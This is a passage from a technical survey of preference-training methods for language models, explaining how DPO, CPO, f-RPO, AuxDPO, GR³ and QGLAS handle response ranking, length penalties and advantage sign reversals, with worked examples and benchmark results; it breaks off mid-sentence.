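Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RGPO*, use rank rewards to separate responses near the top. They argue that training on pairs can learn the right order and still give the best candidates almost the same score, a problem they call rank compression. Their method, originally named RPRO, gives the candidate with rank $r_j$ among $K$ the advantage

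$$a_j=(K-r_j)-\frac{K-1}{2}.$$

For four candidates, the advantages are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. These are again GOPO's values multiplied by a constant, so the method widens small gaps at the top but also ignores how large the gaps are. If four candidates scored 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0, GRPO would reinforce the first three about equally, but the linear reward would discourage the third, although it is almost as good as the best.

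Hsu and colleagues used the method to train Gemma 2B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. The model writes five chains of reasoning per question, and an AI judge rates each for coverage, accuracy and redundancy. The four best chains form the ranked group. Training combines the linear reward with a Bradley-Terry loss on every pair and a KL penalty.

The trained model answered 60.2% of questions correctly on PubMedQA, which tests biomedical research knowledge, and 42.4% on MedQA-USMLE, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam. The much larger Gemma 7B scored 58.1% and 20.4% without examples in the prompt. The difference on PubMedQA was not statistically significant.

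To explain the gains, the researchers compared the full method with direct preference optimisation on chains filtered in the same way. The full method raised accuracy on MedQA-USMLE from 38.3% to 42.4%. On PubMedQA, accuracy barely changed, from 59.9% to 60.2%, but macro-F1 rose from 42.7 to 51.8. Macro-F1 gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" equal weight, so the improvement probably came from the less common answers. Hsu and colleagues attribute the nine-point rise in macro-F1 to the linear reward. But the full method also replaces direct preference optimisation's loss with one that covers every pair in the group, and they did not test that loss on filtered chains without the linear reward.

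## Order in preference training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the baseline in the medical experiments, trains a language model directly on comparisons. There are no scores for an engineer to transform, but the method still has a reward. The formula for the ideal policy expresses each reward as β log(π\*/π_ref) plus a constant that cancels in comparisons, so Rafailov and colleagues define the implicit reward of any policy π as

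$$\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The implicit reward is positive if the policy makes the response more likely than the reference policy does, and negative if it makes it less likely. For a comparison with winner $w$ and loser $l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(w)-\hat r(l)\big).$$

This is the loss that fits a Bradley-Terry reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the score. Each training step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, weighted by $\sigma(\hat r(l)-\hat r(w))$. The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the winner's lead in implicit reward grows. In the original experiments, removing this weight could make the model degenerate. Other losses can replace the logistic one, including symmetric losses designed for mislabelled comparisons.

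### Implicit-reward order and probability order

The loss depends on how far the policy has moved each probability, not on the probabilities themselves. A trained model therefore ranks responses in two ways, by implicit reward and by probability, and the rankings can disagree. They do so in the running example with β = 0.5:

| Response | Reference policy | Ideal policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
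| A | 10% | 23% | 0.41 |
| B | 20% | 25% | 0.11 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 0.01 |
| D | 40% | 22% | −0.29 |

The implicit rewards rank the responses A, B, C, D, with the same gaps as the original rewards, but the probabilities rank them C, B, A, D.

To see when the two rankings agree on a pair, divide the ideal policy's formula for $w$ by its formula for $l$ and take logarithms:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)}=\frac{r(w)-r(l)}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}.$$

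The winner is likelier than the loser only if the left side is positive, which requires

$$r(w)-r(l)>\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}.$$

If the reference policy gives the winner at least as much probability as the loser, any positive reward gap makes the winner more likely than the loser after training. Suppose instead that the reference policy gives the winner a probability of 0.01 and the loser 0.1. With β = 0.1, the gap must exceed 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that more than about 56% of annotators must prefer the winner. A gap of 0.2 leaves the winner only 0.74 times as likely as the loser, while a gap of 0.3 makes it twice as likely. With β = 0.5, the gap must exceed about 1.15, which requires more than about 76% of annotators to prefer the winner.

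Long responses can differ far more in probability. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured the log-ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's under Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a standard deviation of about 47. If the loser's log-probability starts 47 higher, the reward gap must exceed 4.7 at β = 0.1 for the trained model to rank the winner first, which requires 99% of annotators to prefer the winner.

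A low DPO loss guarantees only the order of the implicit rewards. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds how often this order differs from annotators' preferences. If the expected loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, the rate of agreement is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the best possible rate. For ε = 0.01, the gap is at most about 14 percentage points.

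### Ranking accuracy in practice

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) directly measured how models order responses by probability. Their "ranking accuracy" is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the other. Most of the chat models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

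On one of these datasets, four models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% when the researchers divided each log-probability by the response's length. They also calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of annotators prefers the winner, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

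which is the condition above written in terms of annotators. Without the length adjustment, and at the median over a range of values for β, perfect training would have given the four models a ranking accuracy of 93% to 99%. The reference policies therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall.

To find out what happens during training, Chen and colleagues ran DPO on Pythia-2.8B with Anthropic's comparisons. By the time the validation loss reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong probability order. Mostly it widened the winner's lead in pairs that were already right. They prove that a pair reaches the right probability order only when its own loss falls to

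$$-\log\sigma(\beta c),\qquad c=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}.$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. To correct the order, the loss must fall to 0.58 in the example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, and to 0.009 for a pair with $c=47$. The average loss can therefore drop a lot while pairs like the second stay in the wrong order.

### Should the better response be the likelier one?

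Chen and colleagues consider the probability order more important in practice than the implicit-reward order, because users receive responses sampled from the model's probabilities. But they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, partly because response length affects it. Annotators often prefer the longer response, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Dividing the log-probability by length removes some of this effect, but it is unclear how to sample from the adjusted probabilities.

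A good answer can also be phrased in many ways. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, split evenly among 100 phrasings, and gives one wrong answer, always worded the same way, 10% of the time. Each correct phrasing has a probability of 0.5%, so all 100 comparisons with the wrong answer are in the wrong order, even though the model is five times as likely to answer correctly as to give that wrong answer. To correct all 100, training would have to push the wrong answer's probability below 1%. That would be an improvement, but failing to reach it doesn't mean that the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than to answer correctly. Requiring each correct response to be more probable than the wrong one is more reasonable when each answer has only one wording, as in a multiple-choice test.

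In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but as the model moved further from the reference policy, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. *AMaPO* (2025) still uses ranking accuracy as its main measure of training because it takes little compute to measure and predicts response quality while the model stays within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

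Neither order guarantees that good responses become more likely. If the winner's probability drops from 0.01 to 0.008 and the loser's from 0.1 to 0.005, both orders are correct, but the winner is less likely than before. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may be worse. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern late in DPO training, when the winners' implicit rewards stopped growing steadily and the losers' fell sharply. The paper argues that this makes DPO a poor fit for reasoning tasks, where the model must produce the correct answer and not merely a better one.

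### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang, Zhang and colleagues require the policy to make the winner more likely than the loser. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's but still make the loser more likely. In the example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, these policies make the winner more than a tenth as likely as the loser, but still less likely.

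They argue that DPO can get stuck in this region because the weight on each update shrinks as the winner catches up. How much it shrinks depends on the reference policy. In the example, the weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.44 by the time the two responses are equally likely. If the loser starts 47 ahead in log-probability, the weight falls to 0.009 by then, so the updates almost vanish.

At β = 0.1, they estimate that even the ideal policy would put 45.5% of the training pairs in the wrong probability order. This estimate depends on the scale of the rewards, and would be lower if the reward gaps were larger. The average gap they used was about 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that annotators choose the winner only 50.5% of the time.

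Chen and colleagues show that DPO and reward-based training always have the same optimum if the data contain the true share of annotators who prefer each response and the Bradley-Terry model holds. This contradicts, as a general claim, what Yang, Zhang and colleagues also say, that the two methods have different objectives whenever the ideal policy makes a loser more likely than a winner. For example, with a reward gap of 0.2, 55% of annotators prefer the winner. The average DPO loss is then lowest when the gap in implicit reward is also 0.2, which makes the winner 0.74 times as likely as the loser, as in the ideal policy.

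The claimed difference arises when the data contain only one judgment per pair, because the loss then keeps falling however large the chosen response's lead over the rejected one becomes. But this happens whichever response the reference policy favours, and a separate reward model fitted to the same judgments could also widen its score gaps without limit.

Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO) adds a bonus to the KL-regularised objective. The bonus is γ times the average of $\log\pi(w)-\log\pi(l)$ over the training pairs, so despite the name it encourages the probability order instead of imposing it. The corresponding loss is

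$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(w)-\hat r(l)-m\big),\qquad m=\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right).$$

The winner now needs an extra lead of $m$. The reciprocals come from differentiating the logarithms in the bonus and replacing the ideal policy's unknown probabilities with reference probabilities. The paper proves that a large enough γ makes the winner more probable than the loser in every training pair at the optimum.

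In the example with a reward gap of 0.2, a γ of about 0.0003 is enough. The main experiments use 0.25, which would give a margin of 27.5 and make the winner about $e^{275}$ times as likely as the loser at the optimum. For a 200-token response with an average token probability of 0.5, the reciprocal of the response's probability is about $10^{60}$. Margins of that size would swamp the rest of the loss, but results varied with γ, which suggests that the implementation rescales the margins.

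The paper also interprets both methods as margin ranking, which penalises a pair until the winner leads by a target amount. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches

$$\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}-\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi(l)}\right).$$

The target is the reference policy's log-ratio, which is negative if that policy favours the loser. In the example it is −2.3, so the penalty ends once the winner is more than a tenth as likely as the loser. CPO raises the target by $2\gamma/\beta$ in this account, although that matches the margin formula only if both reference probabilities equal 1. The account also describes training at β = 0.1 poorly, because the DPO loss is still 0.58 when the two responses in the example become equally likely, and training continues to raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

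The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. On Arena-Hard, CPO's win rate was 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, a method without a reference policy. CPO's 90% confidence interval overlaps with SimPO's but not with DPO's. On AlpacaEval2, CPO's length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO.

In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from part of the data. They then trained with the remaining comparisons. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval2 from a newer judge, so they are not comparable with the figures above.

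| Share of data used to worsen the reference policy | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO held up much better, though it also fell from its 34.0% with the original reference policy. Another test suggests that much of CPO's advantage comes from the extra margin itself, and that negative targets don't fully explain it. When the researchers kept DPO's loss but replaced every negative reference log-ratio with zero, the model scored only 23.9%, ten points below CPO with the same reference policy.

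### A rank-order theorem for longer lists

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, prove a theorem about both orders for f-RPO, their method for training on ranked lists. f-RPO uses each response as a preferred example against those below it and a rejected example against those above it. In a list of three, the top response has a weight of 0.67 as a preferred example and 0 as a rejected one. The middle response has weights of 0.33 as preferred and 0.22 as rejected, and the bottom response has weights of 0 and 0.78.

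Let $R(y)$ be the ratio of how often $y$ appears as a preferred example to how often it appears as a rejected one, counting these weights. The ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{h(R(y))/\beta}$, where $h$ never decreases. The exact form of $h$ depends on which measure of distance between probability distributions the developer chooses. The theorem has two parts:

- A better response never has a lower implicit reward than a worse one, so the implicit rewards preserve weak order.
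- The policy's probabilities also follow the ranking, again allowing ties, if β is small enough. For every pair of neighbours in which the reference policy favours the worse response, β must be at most $\Delta/b$, where Δ is the gap in $h$ and $b$ is the worse response's lead in log-probability under the reference policy.

Rearranging DPO's condition gives the limit on β. With a gap of 0.2 and reference probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, β can be at most 0.087. The most difficult pair in the dataset sets the limit, so one strong preference for a bad response can force β close to zero, which removes most of the KL penalty's protection.

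The theorem assumes that one underlying quality score determines every ranking and that the candidates are independent samples from one distribution. It also requires that the weights favour higher ranks, as those above do, that the model can represent the ideal policy, and that training reaches it.

Weak order can guarantee little. For example, when the method uses total variation distance, the optimum pushes the implicit reward towards plus infinity for every response with $R>1$ and towards minus infinity for every response with $R<1$. All responses on the same side of 1 tie, so the reference policy alone determines the order of their probabilities.

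Haldar and colleagues had five model configurations answer the same prompts and used a reward model to rank the answers. They kept only lists with clear gaps between neighbouring answers, which left 1,675 prompts for training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with β = 0.1. PL-DPO and Mallows-RCPO are earlier methods for ranked lists. The win rates compare each trained model with the original model.

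| Training method | Pairs in the right probability order | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | – |
| PL-DPO | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 51.9% | 58.8% |
| f-RPO with reverse KL | 56.6% | 70.1% |
| f-RPO with total variation | 55.4% | 81.2% |

The best method left 43% of the pairs in the wrong order and ranked all five answers correctly for only 2.8% of prompts. Training was therefore far from the optimum that the theorem describes. The researchers also adjusted the probabilities for length, which the theorem does not cover. The responses nevertheless improved greatly, and the version with the higher win rate had the lower ranking accuracy. The win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for part of the improvement.

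### How a limited model can reverse the order

All the examples so far used a policy that can represent any set of probabilities, but a real model cannot do this because its parameters are shared. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that with this limitation, DPO can reverse even the implicit-reward order, despite having unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

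Among the implicit rewards the model can express, DPO provably selects the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. If the model can express the true reward, these frequencies do not affect the optimum. Otherwise, they can determine which response gets the higher implicit reward.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. With β = 1, the reversal happens as follows:

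1. The data contain 50 comparisons of the middle and worst responses, and only five for each of the other two pairs.
2. The middle response beats the worst one 73% of the time, but the model starts by predicting 50%. Raising θ reduces this error, and the 50 comparisons push θ up with a total strength of 50 × 0.23 = 11.6.
3. The comparisons that involve the best response push θ down. The five against the middle response contribute 2.3 and the five against the worst contribute 1.9, for a total of 4.2.
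4. θ therefore rises, until the pushes balance at 0.40. Since the best response's probability depends on $-\theta$, raising the middle response has lowered the best one.

The best response now has an implicit reward of −0.4, the middle one 0.4 and the worst 0, up to a shared constant, so the best response ranks last. The reference probabilities are equal, so the responses' probabilities have the same order.

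| | Reference policy | DPO, uneven counts | DPO, equal counts | AuxDPO, uneven counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 33% | 21% | 48% | 51% |
| Middle | 33% | 47% | 21% | 19% |
| Worst | 33% | 32% | 31% | 30% |
| Average true reward | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Reward-based training with the correct reward could not lower the average reward in this way. The reference policy is one of the policies that training can choose, and it has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher than the reference on the objective must also have a higher average reward.

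AuxDPO, the remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward during training. The offsets account for the parts of the reward that the model cannot express. The method restricts them to values that would not affect a policy gradient step from the reference policy. In the example, the best and middle responses must therefore share an offset. With an offset of 1.5 for both and θ = −0.5, the adjusted rewards are exactly 2, 1 and 0, so the counts no longer matter. The middle response still ends up less likely than the worst, because no value of θ can put all three in the right order.

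The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. In tests on two smaller models, AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when only the last layer or a small add-on was trainable, the settings where the theory predicts the most trouble for DPO. These results do not show how often DPO reverses the order of responses in a full-sized model.

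A larger model reduces this kind of error but cannot remove all of it. Wills and colleagues distinguish the error caused by limited capacity from the error caused by preferences that no set of scores can represent, such as cycles. They show that the capacity error can become arbitrarily small as the network grows, while the error from unrepresentable preferences stays the same.

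## How added reward terms reverse rankings

A limited model can reverse the order of responses even when its training data rank them correctly. But in training with an explicit reward, reversals usually happen because engineers add or multiply in a second term to encourage something besides quality. Most often, that is shorter responses.

### When a length penalty reverses a pair

A penalty of λ per token puts a better response $i$ below response $j$ when $\lambda\,(L_i-L_j)>r_i-r_j$. This can happen only if the better response is longer, and it happens once λ exceeds the reward gap divided by the length gap. With the same token counts as before (500 for A, 200 for C, and 100 each for B and D), B overtakes A when λ passes 0.3/400, or 0.00075. C overtakes A at 0.0013, D overtakes A at 0.00175, and D overtakes C at 0.003. The last column gives the expected original reward of the ideal policy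 with β = 0.5.

| Penalty per token | Order after the penalty | Expected original reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | B, A, C, D | 0.50 |
| 0.0015 | B, C, A, D | 0.48 |
| 0.002 | B, C, D, A | 0.47 |
| 0.004 | B, D, C, A | 0.44 |

With a penalty of 0.004 per token, the best response ranks last, and training no longer improves on the reference policy's 0.44. If the rewards of A and B differed by only 0.01, a penalty of 0.000025 per token would be enough to reverse their order. Graded rewards often contain gaps that small.

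### How a bonus changes the sign of other responses

An added term can also affect responses that it leaves alone. If response $i$ receives an extra $\delta_i$, its reward minus the group mean becomes

$$(r_i-\bar r)+(\delta_i-\bar\delta),$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar\delta$ are the group averages. A response with no bonus therefore loses $\bar\delta$ relative to the mean, and its advantage turns negative if it was less than $\bar\delta$ above the mean before.

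Suppose an engineer gives D a bonus of 0.25 for being short. The rewards become 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, so the ranking stays the same. But the group mean rises from 0.55 to 0.6125, which is above B's reward of 0.6, so training now makes B less likely, although neither its reward nor its rank has changed.

Pass/fail rewards have the same problem on easy prompts. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes training a 10-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for correct answers no longer than the median correct answer, 0.5 for longer correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. This rule is strictly order-preserving because every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one. If 10 of 16 answers are correct and half of those are long, the mean reward is 0.47 and the long correct answers have a positive advantage. If 12 are correct and half of those are long, the mean is 0.56, so the long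 correct answers have a negative advantage and training discourages them.

In general, let $p$ be the share of correct answers, $q$ the share of those that are short, and λ the amount that long correct answers lose. Vollmer proves that long correct answers have a negative advantage exactly when

$$p>\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda(1-q)}.$$

The threshold is two thirds when λ and $q$ are both one half. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct answer can also get a negative advantage when training adds other rewards to a correctness reward.

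In Vollmer's run, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 43.9% at step 40 to 34.3% at step 78 as more groups passed the threshold. Vollmer attributes the decline to the negative advantages rather than to brevity, because the model was already writing short answers at step 40. The remedy sets any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. Vollmer used it in later training runs but did not repeat the run that had declined, so there is no direct comparison.

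### Multiplying the reward instead

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue that subtracting a length penalty gives the model a shortcut. If every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong, the shortest one gets the highest reward, so GRPO reinforces short wrong answers. In their tests, additive penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

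Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\tilde r_i=r_i\,S_i,\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{1+\alpha L_i/\bar L},$$

where $\bar L$ is the group's average length and α sets the strength. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 whatever its length. With graded rewards, the adjusted reward minus its mean is

$$r_i\,(S_i-\bar S)+\bar S\,(r_i-\bar r)-\text{Cov}(r,S).$$

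The length term $S_i-\bar S$ is multiplied by the response's reward, so length matters little for poor responses and more for good ones. An additive penalty gives length the same weight for both.

A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with GR³ scored 60.1% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest with about 7,900 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,100 tokens with ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-8B, a general chat model, scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with GR³ and 90.6 with GRPO, and the GR³ responses were half as long.

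Multiplication can still reverse a ranking. A better response $i$ falls below $j$ when

$$\frac{r_i}{r_j}<\frac{1+\alpha L_i/\bar L}{1+\alpha L_j/\bar L}.$$

In the running example, the average length is 225 tokens. With α = 0.33, the value Li and colleagues use for mathematics, A's reward becomes 0.519 and B's becomes 0.523, so B overtakes A. The rule also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, because a negative reward improves as the response gets longer (halving −2 gives −1). For chat, Li and colleagues therefore first subtract the score of a reference response and apply a sigmoid, which makes every reward positive.

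They knew that length could outweigh quality, so they tested values of α. A value passes in a group if a hypothetical response with the group's highest reward and average length does not fall below the mean after rescaling. They chose the largest α that passes in at least 99.9% of groups. This protects a typical top response, but not longer responses or those with rewards only slightly above average.

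Full protection is impossible, however small the penalty, only when all responses in a group earn the top reward. Li and colleagues argue that it is also impossible when most do, but with a single wrong answer in the group, a sufficiently small penalty leaves every correct answer above the mean. In Vollmer's formula, for example, reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the threshold to about 95%, so a group with 15 correct answers out of 16 (about 94%) stays below it.

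### Sign reversals under graded rewards

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how often GR³ changes the sign of an advantage. They took responses saved from earlier training runs and applied GR³ with α = 0.3, first to the original graded rewards and then to four pass/fail versions of them. One version passed every response above the group mean, and the others passed the top 25%, 50% or 75%. The responses, and therefore their lengths, were the same in every case.

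| Source of the rewards | Signs reversed, graded | Signs reversed, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| AI judge with a list of criteria | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| AI judge giving an overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

Graded rewards are more vulnerable because many responses score close to the group mean, so a small change can move them across it. Pass/fail rewards leave a wide gap on either side of the mean.

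The pass/fail figures probably understate the risk on easy prompts, because none of the four versions passes much more than three quarters of a group. When 12 of 16 answers are correct and most are close to average length, GR³ at this strength gives a correct answer a negative advantage only if it is at least about 2.4 times the average length. With 15 correct, about 1.3 times the average is enough.

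The strength of the penalty also matters. Li and colleagues used an α of only 0.00133 for chat, about 225 times smaller than the value here. The two settings are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used GRPO's division by the standard deviation and Weng and colleagues turned it off. That division can magnify a tiny penalty when rewards are nearly equal. GR³'s own test did not prevent the reversals, since every value of α that Weng and colleagues tried, up to 0.6, passed it in at least 99.9% of groups.

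Weng and colleagues tested whether the reversals do any harm by training Qwen3-4B with GR³ and correcting only the advantages whose sign had changed. Training on quality alone raised the model's average score on three benchmarks from 20.5 to 32.0, and "gain retained" is the share of this rise that a method keeps. The last column compares response length with that of the model trained on quality alone.

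| Treatment of reversed advantages | Gain retained | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them reversed | 75.5% | 32.9% |
| Set them to zero | 86.8% | 32.5% |
| Restore the sign but keep the new size | 83.6% | 30.9% |
| Restore the original advantage | 80.0% | 31.4% |

With this reward model, GR³ reversed only about one advantage in twenty, yet setting those to zero recovered almost half of the lost gain. The order of the three corrections is less certain, because the best and worst differ by 0.8 points in average score, and the score of unmodified GR³ varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Restoring the original advantages did not do best, possibly because most of the reversed responses had rewards close to average, which gave little reason to make them more or less likely.

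### Letting quality set the direction

Weng and colleagues conclude that quality should decide whether training reinforces a response, and length should affect only how strongly. Their method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), works as follows:

1. Compute every advantage from the quality rewards alone.
2. Take the responses with positive advantages and calculate their average length.
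3. Give a bonus to those that are shorter than this average. The bonus grows as the response gets shorter and reaches its maximum at half the average length.
4. Leave all other advantages unchanged.

The bonus is never negative and goes only to responses with positive advantages, so it cannot change the sign of any advantage. It does not reward poor responses for being short or penalise good ones for being long.

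The maximum bonus depends on the group. Let $s_{\text{all}}$ be the highest reward minus the 25th percentile, and $s_+$ the range of rewards among the responses with positive advantages. Without division by the standard deviation, the maximum bonus is

$$\lambda_g=s_{\text{all}}\left[\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\left(1-\frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}}\right)\right],$$

with $s_+/s_{\text{all}}$ capped at 1. The main experiments set $\beta_{\min}$ to 0.3 and $\beta_{\max}$ to 0.6. For a given overall spread, the bonus is larger when the good responses have similar rewards and smaller when quality clearly separates them.

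The table applies the method to the running example, and then to a version in which A's reward is 0.65 instead of 0.9.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 500 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Advantage from quality | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Advantage after QGLAS | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Advantage from quality, if A's reward is 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.29 |
| Advantage after QGLAS, if A's reward is 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.29 |

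In the original example, B gets the maximum bonus of 0.195 but still ranks below A, which is much better. When A is only slightly better, the bonus puts B, the shorter response, ahead.

The experiments compare QGLAS with GR³ and with Group Relative Length Control (GRLC), from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). GRLC adds a reward term that favours shorter reasoning and shorter final answers. It also gives a bonus to the response with the shortest reasoning and to the one with the shortest answer, if their quality is in the top fifth of the group.

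Weng and colleagues trained two models on about 13,000 open-ended prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. The benchmarks covered instruction following, difficult chat requests and creative writing. For each method, the table shows a setting that shortened responses by about a third.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: gain retained | Qwen3-4B: reduction in length | GLM-4.7-Flash: gain retained | GLM-4.7-Flash: reduction in length |
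|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR³ | 75.5% | 32.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% |
| GRLC | 74.9% | 31.6% | 68.3% | 31.5% |
| QGLAS | 102.0% | 32.4% | 98.4% | 31.9% |

With Qwen3-4B, QGLAS had an average score at least two points higher than both alternatives in each of three training runs. Its responses also beat theirs in direct comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. Training with either type of AI judge instead of the learned reward model kept 99.4% of the gain and made responses 28% to 29% shorter.

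However, a gain in creative writing offsets losses on the instruction-following benchmark in the average. On that benchmark, training on quality alone lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 29.2 to 26.9, and QGLAS lowered it further, to 26.0. When responses became 46% shorter, QGLAS kept only 74% of the gain.

### Keeping every sign is not enough

Weng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. When they removed a restriction on the bonus, they adjusted the strength so that length again fell by about a third. They also measured how often each change reversed signs on saved responses.

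| Version of QGLAS | Gain retained | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 102.0% | None |
| Add the bonus to the reward, not the advantage | 87.9% | 0.99% |
| Also give bonuses to responses below the mean | 74.6% | 3.80% |
| Also penalise long responses | 83.4% | 2.71% |
| Same maximum bonus for every group | 82.0% | None |

Among the versions that reverse signs, those with more reversals lose more of the gain. But the version in the last row keeps every sign and still loses almost a fifth of the gain, which is more than the version that adds the bonus to the reward loses.

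The fixed maximum was 0.18, the average that the full method had used. Suppose all the rewards in a group lie within 0.02 of one another. A bonus of 0.18 is nine times that range, so length almost completely determines which of the good responses training favours most. The full method would limit the bonus to 0.012. Correct signs therefore do not determine the relative sizes of the advantages, which also affect the trained model.

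### Should near-tied responses keep their order?

QGLAS violates strict order preservation by design, as when B overtakes the slightly better A. Weng and colleagues defend this by distinguishing two kinds of reversal. Reversing the sign of an advantage makes training suppress a response whose quality merits reinforcement, or reinforce one whose quality does not. Reversing the order of two responses that both have positive advantages only changes which one training reinforces more.

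They also counted how often the second kind of change happens. The table covers pairs in which both responses have positive advantages, sorted by how far apart the two advantages were before the bonus.

| Pairs | Learned reward model | Judge with criteria | Judge with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.48% | 3.02% | 1.91% |
| Smallest fifth of gaps | 12.30% | 5.41% | 5.09% |
| Middle fifth | 0.95% | 2.34% | 0.69% |
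| Largest fifth | 0.00% | 0.83% | 0.47% |

Most reversals occur between responses with nearly equal rewards. A learned reward model is least reliable for such pairs, so preserving their exact order may just preserve noise. This is a good reason not to treat every reversal as equally harmful. It does not prove that reversals help, because Weng and colleagues did not test a version of QGLAS that also keeps the order of the good responses.

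Using signs as the standard also calls for caution, because the sign of an advantage depends on which other responses are in the group, whereas the order of two responses does not. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, measured this dependence in a tool-use task with separate rewards for correctness and length, and in some tests a third for format. They checked whether a response's advantages under the different rewards had conflicting signs, then enlarged its group from 4 to 64 responses. The answer changed for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three. Even in groups of 64, replacing the other responses changed the answer for 5% to 6%.

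Comparing responses in pairs can therefore preserve information that signs lose. Xu and colleagues found that 87% to 88% of responses with conflicting signs were still clearly better or worse than at least one other response in the group. A response is clearly better than another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Xu and colleagues add a DPO-like loss to train on these pairs.

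### When one goal hides failure in another

Length is only one possible second goal. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, consider a main goal, such as correctness, and a less important one, such as efficiency. If training adds the two advantages as $A_{\text{main}}+\alpha A_{\text{aux}}$, the sum has the opposite sign from $A_{\text{main}}$ whenever the two advantages have opposite signs and $\alpha|A_{\text{aux}}|>|A_{\text{main}}|$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes this rarer but can't rule it out, because some responses always have a main advantage close to zero.

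When the two advantages disagree, Yuan and colleagues use

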